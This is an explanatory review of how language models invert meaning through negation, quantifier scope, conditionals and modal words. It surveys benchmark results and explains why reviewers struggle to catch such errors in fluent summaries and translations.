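# Meaning-inverting errors in language models and why human reviewers miss them

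## What counts as a meaning-inverting error

A meaning-inverting error makes a fluent text assert, permit or require the opposite of what its source or the facts support. The source is whatever the output should reflect, such as a record, a recording, a contract or a foreign-language original. For example, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a medical record that contains the sentence "Ibuprofen is not safe for this patient" and write "Ibuprofen is safe for this patient." The new sentence is missing only one word and is still good English and on topic, but it could get the patient hurt.

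People use words like "inversion" loosely. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of models that simplify and translate text, counts six "semantic inversions" among the models' outputs, but in the example it prints, a treatment for pneumonia becomes a treatment for urinary tract infection. This is a serious error but not an inversion, since a urinary tract infection is not the opposite of pneumonia.

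### Terms

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. Scope is the part of a sentence that a word such as "not", "all" or "must" applies to. In "The patient did not fall because she was dizzy", the "not" may apply to the fall, meaning she didn't fall, or only to the reason, meaning she fell for another reason. A quantifier is a word for how many, such as "all", "some" or "no". A conditional ties one statement to another with "if", "only if" or "unless". A modal word, such as "may" or "must", expresses possibility, necessity, permission or obligation.

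Comparing an output with its source also requires two terms from logic, entailment and contradiction. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "No sample is contaminated" entails "Not all the samples are contaminated", provided there are any samples. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gives two definitions of contradiction. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true, and under the loose one, if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. The paper uses the loose definition because people see "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as conflicting, even though each could have sold the other a boat.

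### The four families

In the table, ¬ stands for "not", ∀x for "every x", → for "if … then" and □ for "it is required that". C is "the scan is clear" and D is "discharge the patient".

| Family | Correct | Inverted | Logical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The scan does not show a fracture. | The scan shows a fracture. | ¬p against p |
| Quantifiers | Not all the samples are contaminated. | All the samples are not contaminated. | ¬∀xP against ∀x¬P |
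| Conditionals | Discharge the patient only if the scan is clear. | Discharge the patient unless the scan is clear. | ¬C → ¬D against ¬C → D |
| Modal words | The patient need not fast before the test. | The patient must not fast before the test. | ¬□p against □¬p |

Negation has several parts, and any of them can go wrong. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish the cue (the "not" itself), the event (the word the cue acts on directly) and the scope. A system can drop the cue, or keep it and reverse the event, as in their example where "spare no expense" came out in Chinese as "not spend money to buy". Some inversions involve no "not" in either the source or the output. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) separates explicit negation from lexical negation, where the denial is part of a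 word's own meaning, as in "refuse" or "absent". In a summary from *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), Philips was "ordered by the police to cease operations", while in the source it was free to "continue operating without restrictions", an error that a search for missing negations would not find.

When a sentence combines "not" with a quantifier such as "all", its meaning depends on whether "not" is outside or inside the quantifier's scope. If three samples out of ten are contaminated, "Not all the samples are contaminated" is true and "None of the samples are contaminated" is false. "All the samples are not contaminated" can mean either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives "All that glitters is not gold" as the classic case. It also points out that languages have single words for "none" and "never" but, as far as anyone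 has found, no single word for "not all". The weaker claim therefore always depends on word order. A model that rewords an ambiguous source as "none" may invert its meaning without dropping anything.

A patient whose scan is not clear illustrates the conditional row. This patient stays in hospital under "only if" and goes home under "unless", while a plain "if" (C → D) gives no instruction about them. So a model that shortens "only if" to "if" removes a prohibition and adds an order to discharge everyone with a clear scan, which the original left open. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list the step from "if p, then q" to "if not p, then not q" among the plainly invalid inferences. They also warn against reading the arrow as the "material conditional" of classical logic, which makes "if p, then q" true whenever p is false.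 On that reading, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard.

Modal words behave like quantifiers. Holliday and colleagues summarise the standard account, in which "must" means that something is true in every situation the rules allow, and "may" means that it is true in at least one. "Need not" and "must not" therefore differ in the same way as "not all" and "none". A patient who need not fast can eat breakfast or skip it, but one who must not fast has to eat. Changing "must not" to "may" is a more direct inversion because it permits what the source forbids.

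"May not" is worse than any of these, and the drafting rules for international standards show how hard it is to define. The 2001 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, which the Linux Foundation's *Chapter 4. Definitions* reproduces, explained "need not" as "it is not required that" and "shall not" as "is not allowed". The 2018 edition replaced "need not" with "may not" for negative permissions, according to the list of changes from Metanorma, a toolkit for publishing standards. The software standards body OASIS made the same change in its own guidelines. The 2021 ISO/IEC edition then told drafters not to use negative permissions at all. Menzies (2021), a production manager at the International Electrotechnical Commission, said in a webinar that a search for "may not" in existing standards had turned up mostly cases that were "either ambiguous…or wrong". In one of them, about data traffic, lower-priority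 transactions "may not pass" higher-priority ones, which could mean that they are forbidden to pass or that they might not pass. A model that paraphrases such a sentence has to pick one meaning, and a reader who took the other may think the paraphrase is wrong.

### Full inversions and changes of strength

An inversion is full when the source and the output cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) describes two ways this can happen. The two statements can be contradictories, such as "Every patient consented" and "Not every patient consented", in which case exactly one is true. They can also be contraries, such as "Every patient consented" and "No patient consented", which can both be false.

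Several of the pairs above fail this test because, logically, swapping them makes a statement stronger or changes its direction without contradicting it. "None" entails "not all", and "must not" entails "need not". "If" and "only if" often hold together, as in "if and only if".

But readers infer more from a sentence than it logically entails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a speaker who says "Some men are bald" suggests that some are not, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Similarly, "Not all the samples are contaminated" leaves a reader believing that some are, and "need not fast" leaves a patient believing that fasting is allowed. The inverted versions deny these beliefs, so they count as contradictions under the looser standard that de Marneffe and colleagues use. A review process has good reason to treat them that way, because a patient who reads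 "must not fast" will eat breakfast, even though that instruction is logically consistent with "need not fast".

Human languages also shift in this direction. French "il ne faut pas partir" literally means "one needn't leave", but people now use it almost only to mean "one must not leave". The encyclopedia reports many such shifts from the weak negative to the strong one and no attested shift the other way.

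Pure changes of strength are swaps like "must" to "should" or "all" to "most". The source and output can both be true, but the output claims or demands less, or more if the swap runs the other way. These changes are harder to classify because there is no logical cut-off and their importance depends on the document. In an email about lunch, "you must try the soup" and "you should try the soup" mean the same thing. In an international standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so changing "shall" to "should" removes an obligation for a manufacturer who wants to claim conformance.

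Annotators differ on how much a meaning must change to count as an error. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, the guidelines for a 2021 translation task, counts "possibly" turned into "with certainty" as a critical error, but not "strongly recommend" turned into "recommend". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a set of dialogue summaries with hand-marked errors, has a "changed meaning" category that its annotators applied fairly strictly. Models acting as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored below 60 out of 100 on it. The researchers suspect that the models apply a looser standard than the annotators did. Without an agreed rule on how much a claim's strength may change, it is hard to tell whether this is a defect in the models or just a different threshold.

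### Misreading and miswriting

A reversed sentence can come from either of two failures, which people often confuse. The first is misreading, in which the model treats "not safe" in the record as "safe". The second is miswriting, in which the model reads the record correctly and would answer "no" if asked whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient, but omits the "not" from its summary.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats one model as both a generator, which writes output y for input x with probability p_G(y | x), and a validator, which accepts y as a correct response to x with probability p_V(v = 1 | x, y). This notation makes the difference between miswriting and misreading more precise. In miswriting, the generator produces a reversed output that the validator would reject, while in misreading the validator accepts it too. A model that rereads its own summary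 against the record therefore has some chance of catching what it miswrote, but much less chance of catching what it misread.

Most benchmarks test reading. Holliday and colleagues ask whether one sentence follows from others and, in their basic set-up, accept only "yes" or "no". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model a sentence with one negation and has it identify the negating expression, then its scope. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) applies negation rules to items from existing benchmarks. Reviewers usually see a page of prose that a model wrote from a source, rather than answers like these. They can't infer from a model's 95% score on yes/no questions whether it will reverse one sentence in twenty or one in ten thousand when it writes such prose.

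The best-documented case of one of the two failures occurring without the other comes from an old study by Tang and colleagues. They examined translation systems with an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In three of four language directions, the main negation error was dropping the negation cue. For example, a Chinese sentence about Murillo unhappily learning the truth was translated into one beginning "fortunately". The researchers then used a measure called attention flow to estimate how much information could travel from the cue to the decoder. The values ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 and barely differed between cues that the system translated and cues that it dropped (the correlation with the outcome was never above 0.15), so the negation had reached the decoder even when the decoder left it out.

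That looks like miswriting, but attention flow only measures what information could get through, not whether the decoder represented the negation properly. Also, when the system kept the cue but still mistranslated the negation, classifiers trained on the encoder's internal states found the cue less reliably than in correctly translated sentences. This suggests that those errors begin at least partly with reading.

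Something similar happens in newer models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open-weight models which answer negation questions wrongly often contain components that process the negation correctly, and that attention in the late layers then favours a shortcut. So even a test meant to measure reading can fail at the output end. The gap can run the other way as well. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes models that match or beat people at producing content but lag behind them in answering questions about it. And in 

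*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tests what models write. Two small Gemma 3 models from Google kept the polarity of nearly every sentence they translated, and were weak only on negated Chinese sentences.

### Why a missing "not" leaves no trace

English usually puts "not" next to a verb that carries the tense and agrees with the subject, as in "is not safe", "must not operate" and "has not consented", so deleting "not" leaves the sentence grammatical. The same deletion works in Chinese. To build a test set, Tang and colleagues removed the negation from reference translations by hand while keeping them grammatical, which gave them 2,005 pairs of sentences differing only in polarity. They made another 3,062 pairs by inserting a negation. A translation model given the English source still assigned the wrong version the higher probability in about 8% of the deletion pairs, compared with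 1% of the insertion pairs.

Deleting a negation sometimes makes a sentence ungrammatical, because words such as "any" and "ever" usually need one. Without "not", "The patient did not report any pain" becomes "The patient did report any pain." But a language model writes a new sentence rather than deleting words from a finished one, so if it drops the negation, it will most likely write "The patient reported some pain", which is grammatical.

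A fluency error is an error of grammar, spelling or style that leaves the meaning recoverable. Specia's examples include "They was expecting a report" and "Read these instructions careful". A reader can notice and fix these mistakes without seeing the original. But a reviewer would need the patient's record to tell whether "Ibuprofen is safe for this patient" is wrong, and to correct it.

Radiologists who dictate their reports face both kinds of error. According to *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, speech recognition errors range "from trivial spelling errors to alterations of meaning", and finding them depends entirely on proofreading. A proofreader can correct "fractrue" from the report alone, but needs the recording or the scan to catch "fracture" where the radiologist said "no fracture".

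## Tests of negation in language models

Most tests of negation use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the word or structure being tested. For example, a tester shows a model the sentence "Ibuprofen is not safe for this patient" and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for the patient, then deletes the "not" and asks again. The correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", so if the model answers "yes" both times, the "not" had no effect on its answer.

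### Building and scoring a test

The easiest way to make pairs of test statements is to insert "not" into simple true ones, such as "Ibuprofen is a type of medicine". Longer texts need more care. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes CondaQA, a test that starts from Wikipedia passages containing a negation. Each passage comes with three edited versions: a paraphrase, one that changes the scope of the negation, and one that removes the negation. The paraphrase is a control because it keeps the original meaning, so a model that changes its answer is reacting to the wording.

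Tests also differ in what the model has to do. It may have to finish a sentence, answer yes or no, pick one sentence out of several, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In NevIR, it ranks documents for a search query. In xNot360, it decides whether one sentence negates another. *Not What You Meant* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT models were only modestly good at this.

Average accuracy can overstate how well a model handles negation. If a test pairs each yes/no question with its negation, a model that answers every question correctly except for missing the "not" will get all the affirmative questions right and all the negated ones wrong, for an average of 50%. The same model scores 0% if a pair counts only when both answers are right.

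| Model | Affirmative items | Negated items | All items | Pairs with both right | Worse of "yes" items and "no" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the competence floor, a measure from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). It is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. The floor distinguishes the first two rows, but the paired score does not, because a model that always answers "yes" fails every pair even though its problem isn't negation. Only 9 of the 29 models tested in the paper scored above chance on this measure.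 Most of the others tended towards one answer, either "yes" or "no", regardless of the question.

Many papers report only separate accuracies for affirmative and negated items, but these still limit the possible share of pairs in which a model gets both items right. If its accuracy is *a* on affirmative items and *n* on negated ones, that share is at least *a* + *n* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *n*. For example, a model that gets 95% of affirmative items and 85% of negated ones right gets both right in 80% to 85% of pairs.

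### Early results, 2019 to 2023

One of the first tests came from research on human brains. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) introduced NEG-88, a set of 88 sentences for testing BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a text. Of these, 72 use nouns from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, with sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The other 16 come from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg and include some that people might actually say, such as the statement that most smokers find quitting "not very easy".

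Fischler and colleagues had measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how well the word fits its context. After "A robin is not a", people's N400 still indicated that "bird" fit better than "tree". This fast response didn't adjust for the "not", and Ettinger tested whether BERT had the same weakness. The test compares the probabilities BERT gives to the true and false endings. It doesn't check BERT's top guess for the negated sentences, since almost anything can follow "A robin is not a". BERT was clearly insensitive to negation, though the test used a small set of very similar sentences.

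In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) ran six negation benchmarks on models that write text from left to right, as chatbots do, including GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3. In one benchmark, a model had to complete sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of …", and answers such as "painkiller" or "medicine" counted as errors. The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), made the fewest errors, and the error rate rose with model size. The researchers link this to larger models memorising more of their training text, where "ibuprofen is a" often comes before "medicine".

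Models did much worse when the affirmative sentence came before the negated one, because they tended to repeat what they had just read. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, most models did worse than chance, and only models with instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) scored above it. Model size made almost no difference, and telling the models that the task involved negation generally didn't help.

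Negation wasn't the only problem. As Truong and colleagues point out, models of that kind were already close to guessing on ordinary inference tests when given no examples. The models also scored about 50% when asked whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, while BERT had reached 92.5% after being trained for that task. If a model can't do a task without negation, we can learn little about the effect of negation by adding it.

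Also in 2023, García-Ferrero and colleagues built a much larger test, with about 400,000 sentences. According to Hasan and colleagues, the results confirmed that models relied on superficial cues and that training on negated sentences helped but did not fully solve the problem.

### A "not" in the wrong clause

A model may detect a "not" but apply it to the wrong part of the sentence. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) is designed to test for this mistake. It classifies negation by its scope (the whole clause or part of it), its form (a separate word such as "not" or a prefix such as "un-") and its target (the verb or something else). The model is given a long sentence and must choose its "standard negation", the one that reverses the truth of the main clause, from four options.

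In one item, the original sentence says that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. The correct option says that it isn't the second-largest. A second option still says that it is the second-largest but denies that it spans more than 242 million base pairs, which the researchers call local negation. A third says that chromosome 2 is the smallest, which contradicts the original without using "not", and the fourth is a paraphrase. A model that only checks for "not" can't distinguish the correct option from the local negation.

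The definition follows propositional logic, so the negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q", and the negation of "if P, Q" is "P and not Q". The test set has 1,261 items, and random guessing would give an error rate of 75%. The table shows error rates for models that saw no worked examples and had to reply with a single letter. One version of the prompt included a short definition of standard negation, and the other included a step-by-step procedure for producing it.

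| Model | Errors with short definition | Errors with procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 46.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 6.4% |

With the short definition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error rate of 12.5%, about the same as GPT-4.1. Llama 3.2 1B did no better than guessing. The task is unusual, and much of the gap between prompts comes from how well a model understands it. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, made less than half as many errors when given the procedure.

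The types of errors are more informative than the totals. With the procedure, GPT-4.1 got about 81 items wrong, choosing the local negation in 61 and the contradiction in 20. It never chose the paraphrase, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it only about three times in the whole test. Choosing the paraphrase means mistaking a sentence for its own opposite, which is the closest error in this test to reading "not safe" as "safe". This error has almost disappeared in these two models, but Llama 3.1 8B still made it in about 7% of items.

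Some of the remaining errors are technical. For example, the local negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". That option contradicts the original and is wrong only because it negates less of the sentence than the definition requires.

Other scope errors would do real damage in a document. For example, a summary might change a surgeon's note from "The patient, who does not take blood thinners, is ready for surgery" to "The patient, who takes blood thinners, is not ready for surgery." Both sentences contain one "not", so a tool that counts negations would miss the error. So and colleagues also mention, without giving a rate, that models often made this kind of mistake when asked to write standard negations for the test. The models negated a subordinate clause instead, so people had to write those options by hand.

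Training on 3,772 pairs of sentences and their negations reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error rate with the procedure from 48.6% to 27.0%. Eleven adults with native or near-native English did well on average on 50 of the items, but some found the distinctions hard.

### Moral verdicts on "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal worded in both affirmative and negated forms. In one dilemma, a poor repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The model sees either "He should rob the store" or a version with "should not". Hasan and colleagues cite the study as finding that open-source models endorse "prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple ...".

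Both figures are in the paper, but they support a narrower claim than the one in this summary. They cover four small open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, not open models in general. The models judged what a third person should do and were not themselves prohibited from doing anything. Elkins and Chun say explicitly that they did not test whether models obey instructions.

A model counts as "endorsing" the robbery if it agrees with "should rob" or disagrees with "should not rob". On this measure, endorsement rose from 24% for the affirmative proposals to 77% for the negated ones. But the models rejected most proposals in both forms, agreeing with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time.

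Elkins and Chun call this negation-blindness. A model that ignores "not" would produce these averages, but so would one that tends to answer "disagree", as in the second row of the first table. The robbery dilemma fits neither explanation well. The small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not rob". If they had ignored the "not", they would have agreed with both statements about half the time.

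In another dilemma, about a soldier with orders to fire on a building, the small models had an endorsement rate of 100% for both forms. Under the paper's formula, this means the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent, but the paper concludes that the models ignored the negation.

The 100% figure in the summary comes from a more complicated proposal, that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. This wording adds a goal and a condition to the "not". Someone might reject the proposal without approving of robbery, because abandoning the daughter sounds terrible. Elkins and Chun warn against attributing the effect to negation alone.

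They also had two people read 198 of the responses and code what each one really supported. Of the 102 that the formula counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those the model argued against the action. Based on the human coding, estimated support across all 16 models was 34% for affirmative proposals, 26% for negated ones and 42% for the complicated kind. So a simple "not" did not increase real support for the actions overall.

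The more important finding for reviewers is that the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning in 13% of the coded responses, and in 32% of those from the small open models. The format required the verdict before the explanation. In these responses, anyone who read only the explanation would have inferred the opposite of the stated verdict.

The commercial models did better on average. When Elkins and Chun added "not", average endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among the American models and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. The American models changed much more on the robbery, from 40% to 98%, which means they almost always disagreed with the statement that he should not rob the store. This is strange for models of this quality, and it may have more to do with the bare agree/disagree format than with how they read the word "not".

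### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested eight models, including the newest closed models in this section, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When "not" was added to a question, the models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Strong models still make this error, but people rarely ask such questions. A model could also be treating the "not" as a typo and answering the question without it.

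The best evidence on step-by-step reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, comes from the moral dilemmas. Elkins and Chun measured the largest difference in a model's endorsement rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, across four wordings of the same dilemma. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.18 each, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, close to the small open models. Two of the four wordings change more than the negation, so these scores don't isolate the effect of negation.

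In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, a companion audit of 23 models, Elkins and Chun (2026) found that reasoning reduced the swings in some cases but not in others. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1's swing fell from 50 points to 0 in the education dilemmas and from 100 to 62 in the financial ones, but it rose from 0 to 57 in the dilemmas about war. Each area has only two dilemmas, so one odd response pattern can change a score a lot.

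Results on model size have changed since 2023. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025) found that larger models may handle negation better, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues found. So and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to rise with size. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* also reports higher accuracy in English, which has a fairly fixed word order, than in Czech and German. In *Thunder-KoNUBench*, Jung, So and colleagues tested 47 models on Korean and found that negation lowered performance there too.

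Taken at face value, the worse-than-chance scores on simple inference came from 2023 models, and the best models of 2025 almost never confused a sentence with its negation. Errors about which clause a "not" belongs to (scope errors) were still common in 2025. On So and colleagues' hard test, GPT-4.1 made them in about 5% of items with the procedure and 9% with the short definition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in about 11% with the short definition. Nobody in these studies repeated that test with written reasoning, which might remove many of the remaining errors by letting the models check each clause before choosing. The studies also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so it is not known how often those models still make scope errors.

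### From test scores to written documents

There is no good reason to expect GPT-4.1 to get negations wrong in reports as often as it did in the multiple-choice test, where its error rate was 6.4%. So and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, so at that rate a report of 200 sentences would have about 50 negations and about three errors. But the researchers filled the test with long, difficult sentences and wrote wrong options specifically to trap models. A model that summarises a record usually deals with simpler sentences and doesn't have to choose from a list that includes such options.

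The forecast could also be too low, because none of the tests above measures how models handle negation in long records. Test items are mostly single sentences or short passages, and it is clear which sentence matters. In a long record, the relevant "not" may be many pages from where the model must use it, and another note may contradict it.

Forced-choice tests also distort results. A clinician who is unsure can write "possibly" or leave a question open, but a model that has to reply "agree" or "disagree" can't. When Elkins and Chun tried using GPT-4o mini instead of people to classify the responses, it never used the categories for uncertain or refused answers, so automatic scoring would have hidden such answers. The form of the negation can also change a score. Hasan and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between questions with "incorrect" and questions with "not correct".

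Most tests also rely on "not" and a few similar words. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) mixed in expressions such as "doubt", "hardly" and "useless" in a test of whether models can spot made-up content. Negation still lowered accuracy overall, but the effect varied. Llama 3 and Qwen3-4B lost more accuracy than they had with explicit negation alone, while Llama 2's accuracy on summaries rose from 47.5% to 52.5%. A good score on "not" therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on "refused" or "absent", which are common in medical and legal text.

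Google's small Gemma 3 models show that test scores can differ greatly from performance in writing. Gemma 3 4B had one of the worst scores in the moral dilemmas, with a swing of 0.77, but two small models from the same family did well overall in the translation tests of *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. When translating, a model has the source sentence and must restate its content. Writing a summary or a clinical note is much more like this than like judging whether a man should rob a store. A count of reversed sentences in translated or summarised documents therefore gives a better estimate of how many will reach a reviewer than any of these scores.

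## Tests of quantifiers, conditionals and modal words

Researchers have studied quantifiers, conditionals and modal words less than negation, and the results are harder to interpret because competent speakers disagree about some of the answers. A model that gives a "wrong" answer on one of these tests may have reversed the meaning, or its answer may fit a reading that many people share.

### Two readings of one sentence

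"A nurse checked every patient" can mean that a single nurse checked all the patients (∃n∀p), or that every patient was checked by some nurse, possibly a different one each time (∀p∃n). Linguists call the first the surface reading, because it follows the order of "a" and "every" in the sentence, and the second the inverse reading.

If one nurse checked everyone, then every patient was checked by some nurse, so these two readings aren't opposites. A summary that says only that each patient was checked by a nurse is true on either reading, but "the same nurse checked everyone" adds a claim that the source may not have made. In a report on how an infection spread through a ward, that claim could lead investigators to the wrong person.

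English speakers mostly prefer the surface reading. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) tested whether models do too, using two BERT models, three small GPT-2 models and two Llama models with 7 billion parameters. Each model got a short story followed by a sentence such as "Every child climbed a tree". In one version of the story, each child climbs a different tree, and in the other, they all climb the same one. For each version, the researchers calculated the sentence's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the sentence a lower probability. They took the reading with the lower surprisal as the model's preference, then compared these preferences with ratings from native speakers and learners of English and Chinese.

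For "Every child climbed a tree", most models preferred the surface reading, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people again prefer the surface reading, in which one child climbs all the trees, but the models leaned towards the inverse reading. The Llama model trained on English had a surprisal of 4.4 after the surface story and 4.0 after the inverse story. In English, surprisal was statistically significantly lower after the inverse story for four of the seven models, and significantly lower after the surface story for none.

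This looks like a reversal of the human preference, but the models may not have worked out scope at all. For both kinds of sentence, they favoured the story in which different children climb different trees, and they would show the same pattern if they simply found such sentences more likely after that kind of story. Size didn't help much. The GPT-2 models scored highest on the researchers' measure of similarity to people, ahead of Llama models more than 50 times larger.

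Most linguists have held that Chinese sentences of this kind allow only the surface reading, although some experiments suggest otherwise. If the linguists are right, a word-for-word Chinese translation of an ambiguous English sentence loses the inverse reading. Only the two BERT models consistently treated inverse readings as less likely in Chinese than in English, as people do.

Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, had models translate ambiguous sentences into logical formulas, each of which expresses only one reading. The prompt contained the pieces needed for both formulas but no example of an ambiguous sentence. They checked whether a model's top five outputs included both readings. For "Every cow saw a dog" and "A cow saw every dog", none of the seven models, including GPT-3.5, ever produced both.

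Three people also judged 80 ambiguous items, some of which had other kinds of ambiguity, as in "The boy saw the man with the telescope". All three agreed on 42 items, but they disagreed on the other 38. As a group, they favoured the surface reading for both kinds of quantifier sentence. Codegen-16B, a model trained on text and code, did too. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' result for "A child climbed every tree". The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that writes a formula from left to right can follow the word order, which gives the surface reading.

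People's judgements also varied with the words in the sentence, while Codegen-16B gave nearly all the quantifier sentences of one type the same extreme probability. A reviewer will therefore usually see only one reading, with no hint that another was possible. But the models could produce both readings when the prompt included ten worked examples, some with each reading, and the mix in the output roughly followed the mix in the prompt. Codegen-16B was also less confident at the quantifiers, where the two formulas diverge, so a system might be able to flag these places for a person to check.

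All these models are old, and the quantifier sentences in both studies combine "every" with "a". According to Fang and colleagues, an earlier study by Kamath and colleagues (2024) also covered only English "every … a" sentences. None of these studies tests the scope ambiguity most likely to invert a meaning, which occurs in sentences like "All the samples are not contaminated", where choosing the wrong reading turns "not all" into "none".

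### How much is "some"?

Words like "some" and "most" are vague even without a second quantifier or a "not" in the sentence. Li, Menon and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* with QuRe, a set of 744 Wikipedia sentences that originally contained percentages. Three people rewrote each sentence, replacing the percentage with one of 15 words. The table shows the average percentage that each word replaced.

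| Word | Average share | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.7 |
| Few | 7.4% | 8.7 |
| Some | 22.5% | 18.5 |
| Moderate | 36.9% | 15.4 |
| Most | 68.7% | 19.3 |
| All | 88.5% | 8.7 |

The figure for "all" is surprising, since in textbook logic a single exception makes an "all" statement false. The list of words had no "almost all", which may have led people to choose "all" for figures like 95%. Agreement on the choice of word was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37 (0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

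These people did what a model does when it summarises "23 of the 100 samples" as "some of the samples", so their choices indicate which changes would mislead a reader. Replacing "some" with "most" roughly triples the average share, and replacing it with "few" cuts it by two-thirds. The two changes are equally easy to make and grammatical, and neither strictly contradicts the original.

Li and colleagues then tested how well small models could recover the percentages. They began with a literal method, which scores how strongly "Some kites are made of plastic" implies "30% of kites are made of plastic", then does the same for every other percentage. For this sentence, the method gave a range of 80–100%, which fits the strict logic of "some" but not what most people would understand by it.

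The second method works backwards from the speaker. It asks which word a speaker would choose if the true share were 30%, then applies Bayes' rule:

L(p | q) ∝ S(q | p) × P(p)

Here p is the percentage, q is the quantifier, S is the probability that a speaker would choose q to describe p, and P(p) is how likely p is before q is considered. This method gave a range of 10–50% for the kites, which 62% of the human judges preferred. On QuRe, the improvement was small. With RoBERTa, a model from 2019, the top guess was in the correct range 25% of the time, compared with 24% for the literal method and 8% for random guessing.

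### Inferences with "if", "must" and "might"

Holliday and colleagues ran the broadest test of conditionals and modal words, on 29 models from 2024 or earlier. For each inference pattern, they wrote 20 ordinary examples and 20 with invented words such as "blimmed" and "zargled", so that a model couldn't answer from its knowledge of the world. Answers to the two sets were highly correlated (0.85), which suggests the models were mostly responding to the form of the sentences.

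The table lists the 11 patterns whose status is uncontroversial, with hospital examples in place of the original ones.

| Pattern | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. The scan is clear. So Ana goes home. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. Ana doesn't go home. So the scan isn't clear. | Yes |
| Ruling out an option | The fracture is in the left wrist or the right. It isn't in the left. So it's in the right. | Yes |
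| "Might not" to "not must" | The lump might not be cancer. So it's not the case that it must be cancer. | Yes |
| "Not must" to "might not" | It's not the case that the lump must be cancer. So it might not be cancer. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. Ana goes home. So the scan is clear. | No |
| Denying the antecedent | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. The scan isn't clear. So Ana doesn't go home. | No |
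| Conversion | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. So if Ana goes home, the scan is clear. | No |
| Negating both halves | If the scan is clear, Ana goes home. So if the scan isn't clear, Ana doesn't go home. | No |
| Splitting "must" | The infection must be in the lungs or the bladder. So it must be in the lungs or it must be in the bladder. | No |
| Merging two "mights" | Ana might be in the scanner, and she might be in the canteen. So she might be in both. | No |

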